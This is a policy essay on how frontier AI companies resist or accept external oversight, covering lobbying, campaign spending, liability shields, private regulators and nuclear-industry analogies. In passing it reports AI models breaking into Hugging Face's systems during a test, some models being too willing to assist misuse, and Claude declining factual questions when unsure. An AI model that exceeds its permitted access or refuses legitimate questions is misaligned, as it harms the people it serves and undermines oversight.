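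The organisers also made what amounts to an accusation of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* alleges that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the only funders of AI safety organisations, and that researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing grants or jobs. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so their influence as donors will probably grow. But the funding claim is exaggerated, since METR takes no money from the developers or their staff and has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety case. The fear is plausible and would leave little evidence, but nobody has documented an evaluator changing a finding because of it.

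Legislators are a more direct route to capture because they decide what overseers may do. In May 2026 Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by AI investors and OpenAI's president, backed Representative Jay Obernolte in his California primary, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Two months later he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would displace state laws, as the group wants. But the bill would also let officials halt a model, a power that a captured legislator would be unlikely to include.

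### Opposing new powers

#### Lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group, while the companies' declared figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting rules, which also make it hard to compare the companies exactly.

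Larger technology companies have more staff in Washington. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, 174 of whom worked for Alphabet or Meta. The companies' lobbying spending is tiny relative to their sales. In its record quarter for lobbying, Anthropic spent about 15 minutes' worth of revenue on it.

AI developers' interest in Washington grew after June, when the government used export controls to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Rules on releasing new models became a main subject of lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). OpenAI also discussed safety oversight and protection from antitrust law for rivals that share information. Lobbying filings list the subjects discussed but not what the company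 asked for. According to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), the spending figures don't show whether a company supported a measure or whether it got what it wanted. They therefore can't be used to distinguish lobbying for stricter audits from lobbying against them.

#### Campaign money

Campaign spending is easier to interpret because the groups behind it say what they want. Most of it goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. The two main AI networks were on opposite sides in the 2026 midterms.

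| Group | Main backers | Aim | Money | Midterm results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Light national rules in place of state laws | At least $54 million spent | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic and other safety advocates | Stricter oversight | More than $63 million spent | 10 of 17 candidates won |
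| Meta's four committees | Meta | State politicians friendly to AI | $65 million given, $25 million later refunded | No overall count |

The results for the two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised, according to federal records examined in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Meta's contributions appear in tax and state filings, and The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* reports that the company would not explain the refunds.

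Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better, because it backed many candidates in safe seats, often people with little record on AI. Public First took on harder races and helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. Some of Leading the Future's winners may also disappoint it. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules.

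The contest that best fits the definition of resistance was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Alex Bores had written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first target. It spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. The spending may not have decided the result, since the side with less money won and many other factors affect a primary. But any legislator considering a similar bill now knows they could be targeted too. Winning also cost Leading the Future a second donation of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

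#### Federal override

Opponents of state regulation would gain most from federal override, a national law that displaces state laws on the same matter. AI companies tried and failed to persuade Congress to bar the states from regulating AI, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip such a ban from a budget bill. That November a group affiliated with Leading the Future began a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2025). The White House issued an executive order against state AI laws in December, but only Congress or a court can set such laws aside.

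Supporters of overriding state AI laws say that companies can't comply with 50 sets of rules. This is a reasonable complaint in principle, and a neutral party can check it. It is weak so far for frontier safety, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois have similar core duties. A law firm advises on Mondaq that a developer can meet all three with one compliance programme.

Whether a federal override of state laws amounts to resistance depends on what replaces them. The 2025 ban would have stopped the states from acting and put no federal safety rules in place, so overseers would only have lost powers. The FRONTIER Act would replace Illinois's audits with broader federal ones. A company could support that bill in good faith, or it could support the override and then work to remove the audits before the final vote.

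Voters seem to have made override on its own less likely. Democrats won both chambers in November, many of them after campaigning against technology companies, and two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do more harm than good. But a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome determined opposition. That rule makes both override and federal oversight hard to pass.

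#### Pledges in place of rules

In 2023 the companies said they meant to keep their White House commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Congress passed no such law. The September 2026 accord produced a second set of promises, again with no penalty for breaking them.

The administration preferred pledges, and the companies did not force that choice on it. OpenAI had written three weeks earlier that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Signing a pledge does not by itself reduce anyone's power, but it becomes resistance if a signatory later cites the accord as a reason to reject a binding law. Observers can check for this once Congress takes up the FRONTIER Act or its successor.

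### Cooperation

OpenAI has endorsed several laws that would bind it, including Illinois's SB 315, which it called "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", according to the same law firm. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, the company published a governance framework designed to fit the three states' rules. The endorsement let legislators tell trade groups that a leading developer thought the audits workable. It also committed OpenAI to little, because the audit is narrow and the fines are small. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that the company had backed a state bill in April 2026 to limit liability for catastrophic harm. That liability could cost it far more than SB 315.

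On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including the two on AI auditors. The legislature had already passed them and Newsom signed both auditor bills the same day, so the endorsement came too late to affect their wording. In the announcement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admitted that OpenAI had not backed some of these bills before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in what models could do. He also called for a duty to notify any organisation whose security a model breaks through during testing, which would have applied to OpenAI in July.

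OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act was a bigger step because it was the first time the company had backed a specific federal mandate for outside assessors, who would judge more than compliance. Lehane told one of the bill's sponsors in September that the company could support the requirement for independent verifiers, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports parts of the bill, so this was not an endorsement of the emergency orders that could halt a model.

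Developers have also accepted assessments that no law required. Besides their agreements with the federal testing centre, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Anthropic found that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when it was unsure. OpenAI later let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken in embedded evaluators, despite limits on what the evaluators may see and disputes over what they may publish. When Amodei proposed this in September, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said only that the "direction is correct", The Business Times reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

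These assessments gave outsiders information they had no legal right to demand, and some of it embarrassed the companies. But a developer can withdraw voluntary access, so such access is much better evidence of what a company was willing to show than of what it would accept if it could not refuse.

### What the record shows about motive

Developers had commercial reasons to ask for regulation when they did. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) notes that the September appeals came before the midterms and ahead of planned share sales. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and its backing of SB 53 in 2025 supports that claim. OpenAI pointed to its pause in training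 its most advanced models.

OpenAI's change of position has at least three possible explanations. It may have learned from the July break-in that its own controls were inadequate, as its statements suggest. It may have wanted to repair its reputation before selling shares. Or it may have decided that audits were coming anyway and that it was better off helping to design them. Each would explain why OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 and asked for a stronger version in 2026, so the sequence of events doesn't show which of them are true.

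A company may have more than one motive. OpenAI lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws it has supported, yet its president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to the group that spent $8 million to defeat the law's author. Brockman gave his own money, and many of his colleagues opposed what it paid for. Employees, executives and investors can want different things, and a company's public position may reflect whichever of them had the most influence at the time.

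Better evidence would come from actions that hurt a developer's own interests or from what it does in private. A developer that supported a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be hard to accuse of seeking protection from competition. Internal messages could show whether executives expected an audit to find anything. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection laws, has sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about safety incidents. Those subpoenas or California's suit against OpenAI could uncover such messages.

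## Designs meant to reduce resistance

Legislators can make resistance less worthwhile without settling why a developer resists. They can reward a company for accepting an audit, for instance with protection from lawsuits, or remove a reason for refusing one, such as the fear that rivals will skip theirs and pull ahead. Such a bargain must make the company better off accepting oversight than fighting it, and the concessions that win its consent must leave the overseer able to learn about the company's conduct, judge it and bind the company.

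It is easy to design oversight that companies will accept, or oversight that gives officials real power, but harder to do both. Companies would accept a certificate that nobody checks. A ban on training new models would give officials ample power, but companies would have strong reason to fight it. A law can bind companies without their consent, but they lobby legislators, and their staff can answer inspectors' questions fully or grudgingly. Their consent is therefore worth seeking if the concessions it requires are small enough.

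### Relief from lawsuits

An early version of California's SB 813 offered developers a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, short of intentional misconduct, if their AI models and applications were certified by private bodies chosen by the state attorney general. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that notices serious problems in certified driving software and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and the analysis also warns that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards.

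Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, proposed narrower protection from lawsuits in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could volunteer for yearly audits by a licensed private body, and those that passed could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misused their models. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would also remain liable for their own use of a model, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July break-in.

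Ball argues that a phone company is not liable for frauds committed by telephone, and that intelligence has even more uses than a telephone. He thinks few AI developers would stay in business if they were liable for every misuse. The comparison is weaker for the worst misuse, because phone companies do not screen calls, while AI developers already run classifiers that screen requests for help with biological weapons. The threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to improve those classifiers.

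#### A shield that lowers safety

Suppose a developer's model has a 3% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident if the developer takes no precautions. Testing costs $20 million a year and monitoring costs $30 million, and each lowers the chance by one percentage point. If courts would make the developer pay 40% of the damage, each precaution saves it an expected $40 million a year, so it buys both.

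The state then offers complete immunity to any developer that passes a $5 million audit, which requires the testing but overlooks the monitoring.

| | Precautions | Audit | Expected damages | Developer's total cost | Yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $50 million | None | $40 million | $90 million | 1% |
| Complete immunity | $20 million | $5 million | None | $25 million | 2% |
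| Liability cut to 32% of the damage | $50 million | $5 million | $32 million | $87 million | 1% |

The developer accepts because it saves $65 million a year. It also drops the monitoring, since preventing an accident no longer saves it money. The public's expected loss rises from $100 million to $200 million a year, and victims who could have recovered 40% of their losses get nothing.

The repair is to reduce liability without abolishing it. Let *s* be the share of the damage that a certified developer would still pay. The developer keeps monitoring only if

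*s* × $100 million ≥ $30 million,

so *s* must be at least 30%. It volunteers for the audit only if the relief is worth more than the fee,

(40% − *s*) × $100 million > $5 million,

so *s* must be below 35%. Any share between the two meets both conditions, and the last row of the table uses 32%.

Alternatively, the state could keep complete immunity and also require monitoring in the audit. The developer would accept, at a cost of $55 million, and the chance of an accident would stay at 1%. But the developer would have no reason to adopt the next useful precaution until an auditor demanded it, and victims would still get nothing.

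The example changes if liability is weak to begin with. If courts would make the developer pay only 10% of the damage, lowering the chance of an accident by one percentage point would save it $10 million, and it would take no precautions. Complete immunity in return for testing and an audit would then cut its costs from $30 million to $25 million and lower the chance of an accident from 3% to 2%. Much of the disagreement over liability shields therefore depends on how often victims would win without one, and there are too few AI cases to tell.

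#### What happened to the offer

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence. This resembles the fix in the example, and Ball had suggested something similar for very large harms. But legislators cannot set a developer's share of the damage at 32%; they can only change the rules of proof and leave the result to the courts.

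Later amendments also removed the presumption. Under the enacted text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The law thus cedes almost no power and gives developers little reason to get an audit.

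Immunity did not win the industry's support. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the 2025 version that contained it, partly because they found the standards vague and thought the certifying bodies might leave out industry's views. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance opposed the final version, fearing a separate Californian regime. These groups represent many companies that only use AI, so frontier developers might have valued immunity more.

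Environmental law offers better evidence that limited relief from penalties can work. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the fine for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. It can still take back whatever a company saved by breaking the rule, and victims can still sue. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that plants were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity for what they disclosed, and also if inspectors had recently visited them or taken action against them.

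### Regulators that compete for clients

Ball took much of his plan from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposed that governments license several private regulators and require each company to choose one. Companies could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, and regulators would compete to invent better ways of checking companies.

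Letting developers choose their regulator would ease their fear of a slow agency that does not understand the technology. But the public would lose some control over how strict the checks are, because a company could leave a regulator that asks too much. Earlier models and experiments point to this risk. In Gujarat, the same auditors reported more violations at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had.

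American banking has tried a similar system, in which lenders could choose between federal regulators by changing their type of charter, and the regulators depended on fees from the firms they supervised. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Fees from Washington Mutual, which the office also supervised, covered more than a tenth of the office's budget. Both lenders ran into ruinous losses within two years, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. Falling house prices would have hurt both firms under any regulator, but the fees gave the office a reason to please them.

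Ball's safeguard against this is collective punishment. If a lax private regulator misses serious misconduct, the government can revoke its licence, and every company it has certified loses its legal protection. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid careless regulators. But officials may not dare to use the power. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four big accounting firms. In 2005, prosecutors let KPMG settle a criminal tax-shelter case for $456 million instead of indicting it, and many observers thought they feared losing another firm. If three of the five leading AI developers used the same regulator, revoking its licence would be just as awkward.

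*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes introducing competition much more cautiously. Government examiners would do all the work at first and keep a share of it throughout. Once enough qualified private verifiers exist, a developer could choose one to work alongside the government. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A lenient verifier would then be easy to spot, because another would have examined the same risk. But the plan requires more verifiers than exist today, and it gives developers less choice than Hadfield's does, so they would have less reason to support it.

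### Federal override in return for audits

Developers' most frequent complaint about state laws is that there may soon be too many of them. OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that Congress build on what the California, New York and Illinois laws have in common, require yearly outside audits, as only Illinois now does, and override state laws on the same risks. The federal testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The blueprint also opposes blanket protection from liability.

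OpenAI would probably accept the exchange, but the public would wait longer for its benefits. Khan (2026), in a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that Congress can override state laws in a day, whereas testing methods and qualified assessors would take years to develop. In the meantime, there could be no working regime at either the state or federal level. Khan also notes that pre-release evaluation would bind developers only to the extent that the testing centre had enough staff to keep up with them.

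#### The same exchange in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would give the public more than OpenAI's blueprint, because it includes emergency orders that can stop a model. But it would still override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports with no delayed start, while its own requirements would take effect later. Developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and officials would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. The largest developers would not need a licensed verifier until a year after the first verifier with room for clients received its licence.

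The gap would be partial, because emergency orders would be available at once and developers would immediately have to publish a report with each new model. It is unclear whether existing state laws would lapse, because the bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers, and lawyers could argue that a law already in force is not new. Congress could close the gap and resolve the ambiguity by letting each state duty expire on the day its federal replacement begins.

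The bill would leave states more power than the word "override" suggests. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules, although a federal case would take priority. General laws, such as the ones California is using against OpenAI, would also remain in force. But states could no longer write stricter safety rules. ARI's proposal would let them do so by treating federal law as a minimum, and would end the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would protect the public better if the federal rules turned out to be weak, but it would give companies little of the uniformity they want.

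The bill offers developers another benefit that harms the public less. Its emergency procedure would be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe. At present they improvise, as they did when they used export controls to halt Anthropic's Fable. ARI writes that the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. A developer that has been through this might prefer a stronger power with known limits to the vaguer one officials use now.

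### An industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American securities brokers. Brokers fund FINRA and hold some seats on its board, but those who deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules and can overturn FINRA's decisions.

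Self-regulation under government supervision gives an industry a say in its own rules and inspectors who know its business, while the government keeps final authority. Its record is mixed. A review that FINRA, the U.S. brokerage industry's self-regulator, commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received warnings about the financier Allen Stanford years before his $7 billion fraud collapsed, and had not followed them up properly. The SEC had also received warnings and been slow to act, so government inspectors would not necessarily have done better.

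In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the AI version, in which developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The voluntary stage meets the consent condition but not the power condition, because a company that disliked a finding could leave. A compulsory stage could meet both, but Hassabis would start it only after the process had been shown to work, and the participating companies could influence whether that happened.

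Nguyen and colleagues would also limit what each funder can pay for. Companies could fund shared testing tools, but only neutral donors or the government could fund the work of deciding what counts as safe. Agreements lasting several years would tie each company's funding to access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw one while keeping up the other. These agreements would give less power over developers than FINRA has over brokers, because a company can break a contract and pay damages, whereas an expelled broker has to find other work.

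The White House was reviewing a similar plan in July, according to a Bloomberg report that Nguyen and colleagues cite. In September it chose the voluntary accord instead.

### What nuclear power got right

The nuclear industry shows how self-policing can work alongside a strong regulator. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it frightened the public and threatened every company that ran a reactor. Within nine months the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

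About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other plants watches a plant at work for a couple of weeks and then grades it. The grades stay confidential, but INPO has shared them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The grades also affect the price of property insurance from the industry's mutual insurer. The Price-Anderson Act gives owners another financial reason to care how other plants are run. It limits the industry's liability but makes reactor owners contribute up to about $160 million per reactor to a common pool after a very large accident at any plant.

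The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, stations its own inspectors permanently at each nuclear plant. They can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The plant must also give them a free office. The NRC normally moves inspectors after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the company. By contrast, OpenAI can choose which of its employees Apollo Research may question.

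#### How the two checks worked together

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of INPO, Joseph Rees concluded that it depended on the regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. The plant's owner listened to INPO only after this order, when INPO pressed the company's directors to act. Its two most senior executives left the following year.

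Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well a reactor runs, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. The NRC also tightened its rules over the same period, and owners had commercial reasons to keep their plants running, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

Both checks have also failed. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have found the damage sooner. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense.

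#### What AI lacks

An AI developer needs no licence, so a bad report does not threaten its right to operate. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would create part of that threat, but only when a catastrophe was imminent. The NRC could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because its operators were asleep, without waiting until an accident was imminent.

AI developers also compete much more directly than electricity companies did in 1979, when most had local monopolies and could explain to one another how to maintain a pump without losing business. An AI developer that described its monitoring system in detail might help a rival build a better model. When one developer has an accident, its customers can move to another, whereas a frightened public in 1979 could have turned against every reactor. The Hugging Face break-in led to new promises from several developers, but California sued only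 OpenAI.

Much of the early expertise in nuclear inspection came from the US Navy, which had been running reactors since the 1950s, so inspectors could learn the work without first joining the companies they would inspect. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the first nuclear submarine. No public body has trained people on a similar scale to run frontier AI models. A reactor may run for decades with few basic changes, so a visit every two years can catch most problems, but AI developers would release several generations of models between visits.

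Congress could create a licence and make all developers pay into a common pool after any developer's accident, which would give each of them a reason to report the others' carelessness. Removing the rivalry among developers or slowing the technology down would be much harder.

### Purchasing rules

A government can require audits of the models it buys without regulating developers. OpenAI's blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would let states set their own purchasing conditions, so California could demand stricter audits from its suppliers even if federal law overrode its own AI rules.

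Such rules do little to reduce a developer's dislike of oversight, but they give it a reason to accept some. Cloud providers have accepted a similar arrangement since 2011. They must pass a common security review, usually by an accredited outside assessor, before federal agencies use their services widely. The provider pays the assessor, which brings back the auditee-pays problem, but the agencies decide whether the result is good enough.

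For years the Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Too many overstated it, and in November 2025 the department began phasing in outside assessments.

Government contracts also give officials little leverage over the richest developers. Anthropic gave up Pentagon work worth up to $200 million, about what it now earns in revenue every 26 hours, rather than drop two restrictions. Purchasing rules would have far more effect if large private customers copied them. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from large business customers, and a bank might well ask its AI supplier for the audit report the government had already requested.

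A purchasing rule also fails the power condition if the buyer cannot do without the product. An agency that has built its work around one model may waive the audit rather than switch to another model.

### Protecting auditors from lawsuits

Legal protection for auditors removes one way a company can resist, but doesn't change its motives. A developer that cannot dispute a finding can still sue the people who published it, and a small nonprofit may give in because it cannot afford lawyers. In 2023 X, Elon Musk's social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published research on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had needed lawyers for months.

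The FRONTIER Act protects licensed verifiers almost completely from lawsuits by victims of a catastrophe, but much less from lawsuits by developers. A developer that lost customers over a harsh report could still sue for breach of contract or disclosure of secrets. The bill gives ordinary yearly auditors no immunity. A better rule would bar developers from suing over an honest finding within the scope of an audit, and let victims sue careless auditors. Victims' suits would raise the cost of insuring auditors, so legislators might have to cap damages to attract them.

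Protection for auditors easily meets the power condition, but developers gain nothing from it. Legislators would have to combine it with something developers want.

### Rules for every rival at once

A developer that is more worried about its rivals than about being audited may welcome a rule that binds them all. In the two-company race described earlier, each company needed to be 71% sure that the other would slow down before slowing down itself. An enforceable rule could give them that confidence without reducing the overseer's power.

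OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's compulsory audits. Both have also asked for federal rules, but they want to give officials very different powers. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), Amodei wrote in June 2026 that officials should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, much as they ground an unsafe aircraft. Anthropic's accompanying plan would require every covered developer to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review and could criticise the company's conduct during it. These terms are close to those METR later received.

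This support is good evidence that a common rule weakens one motive for resistance, but not that the companies would accept a strict rule. Each may hope to shape the details, and neither has yet had to obey a federal order to withdraw a model.

The rule also has to cover the competitors that matter, but foreign developers and those whose models fall just below a legal threshold may stay outside it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the amount of computing power at which the law applies but not lower it, even though better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. A developer could eventually build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. ARI's plan would have the regulator adjust the threshold as it became less reliable and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

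### Promises that are hard to undo

A company can also bind itself to oversight before anyone orders it to, perhaps because its founders distrust their successors or because it wants to reassure recruits and officials. Since the company has already consented, the value of its promise depends on who can cancel it.

| Arrangement | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
| A published safety framework | The company, which in some states must publish the change and justify it |
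| Status as a benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit | In Delaware, the directors and a majority of the voting shares |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A large enough majority of stockholders, under the rules Anthropic described in 2023 |
| OpenAI's undertakings to California and Delaware | OpenAI, if the two attorneys general agree or do nothing |

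A safety framework is the weakest of these, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its promise to pause. Benefit corporation status is not much stronger. Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up the status by 2024, which was not widely known until 2025.

Anthropic's trust is harder to remove, because the trustees choose most of the board and have no shares to protect. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote. If that rule survived the stock market listing, other shareholders could not weaken the trust without the founders, but the founders could weaken it with enough help from other investors.

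OpenAI's commitments are the strongest because it made them to public officials. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the plan, since a charity controlled OpenAI and states supervise charities. They let it go ahead in return for several promises. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider its mission and disregard shareholders' profits.

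The safety committee still has limits. Its chair is barred from the company's board, but most of the foundation's other directors sat on it when the agreement took effect, so the two boards largely overlapped. The committee's power to stop releases also does little about models that the company never meant to release, and the committee was already in place when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back, which suggests that directors may hesitate to use a power that staff and investors oppose.

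The attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI broke its promises, and because both are elected, voters have some influence over enforcement. A successor might care less about the promises. Other states cannot easily copy the arrangement because it grew out of OpenAI's origins as a charity, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all began as businesses.
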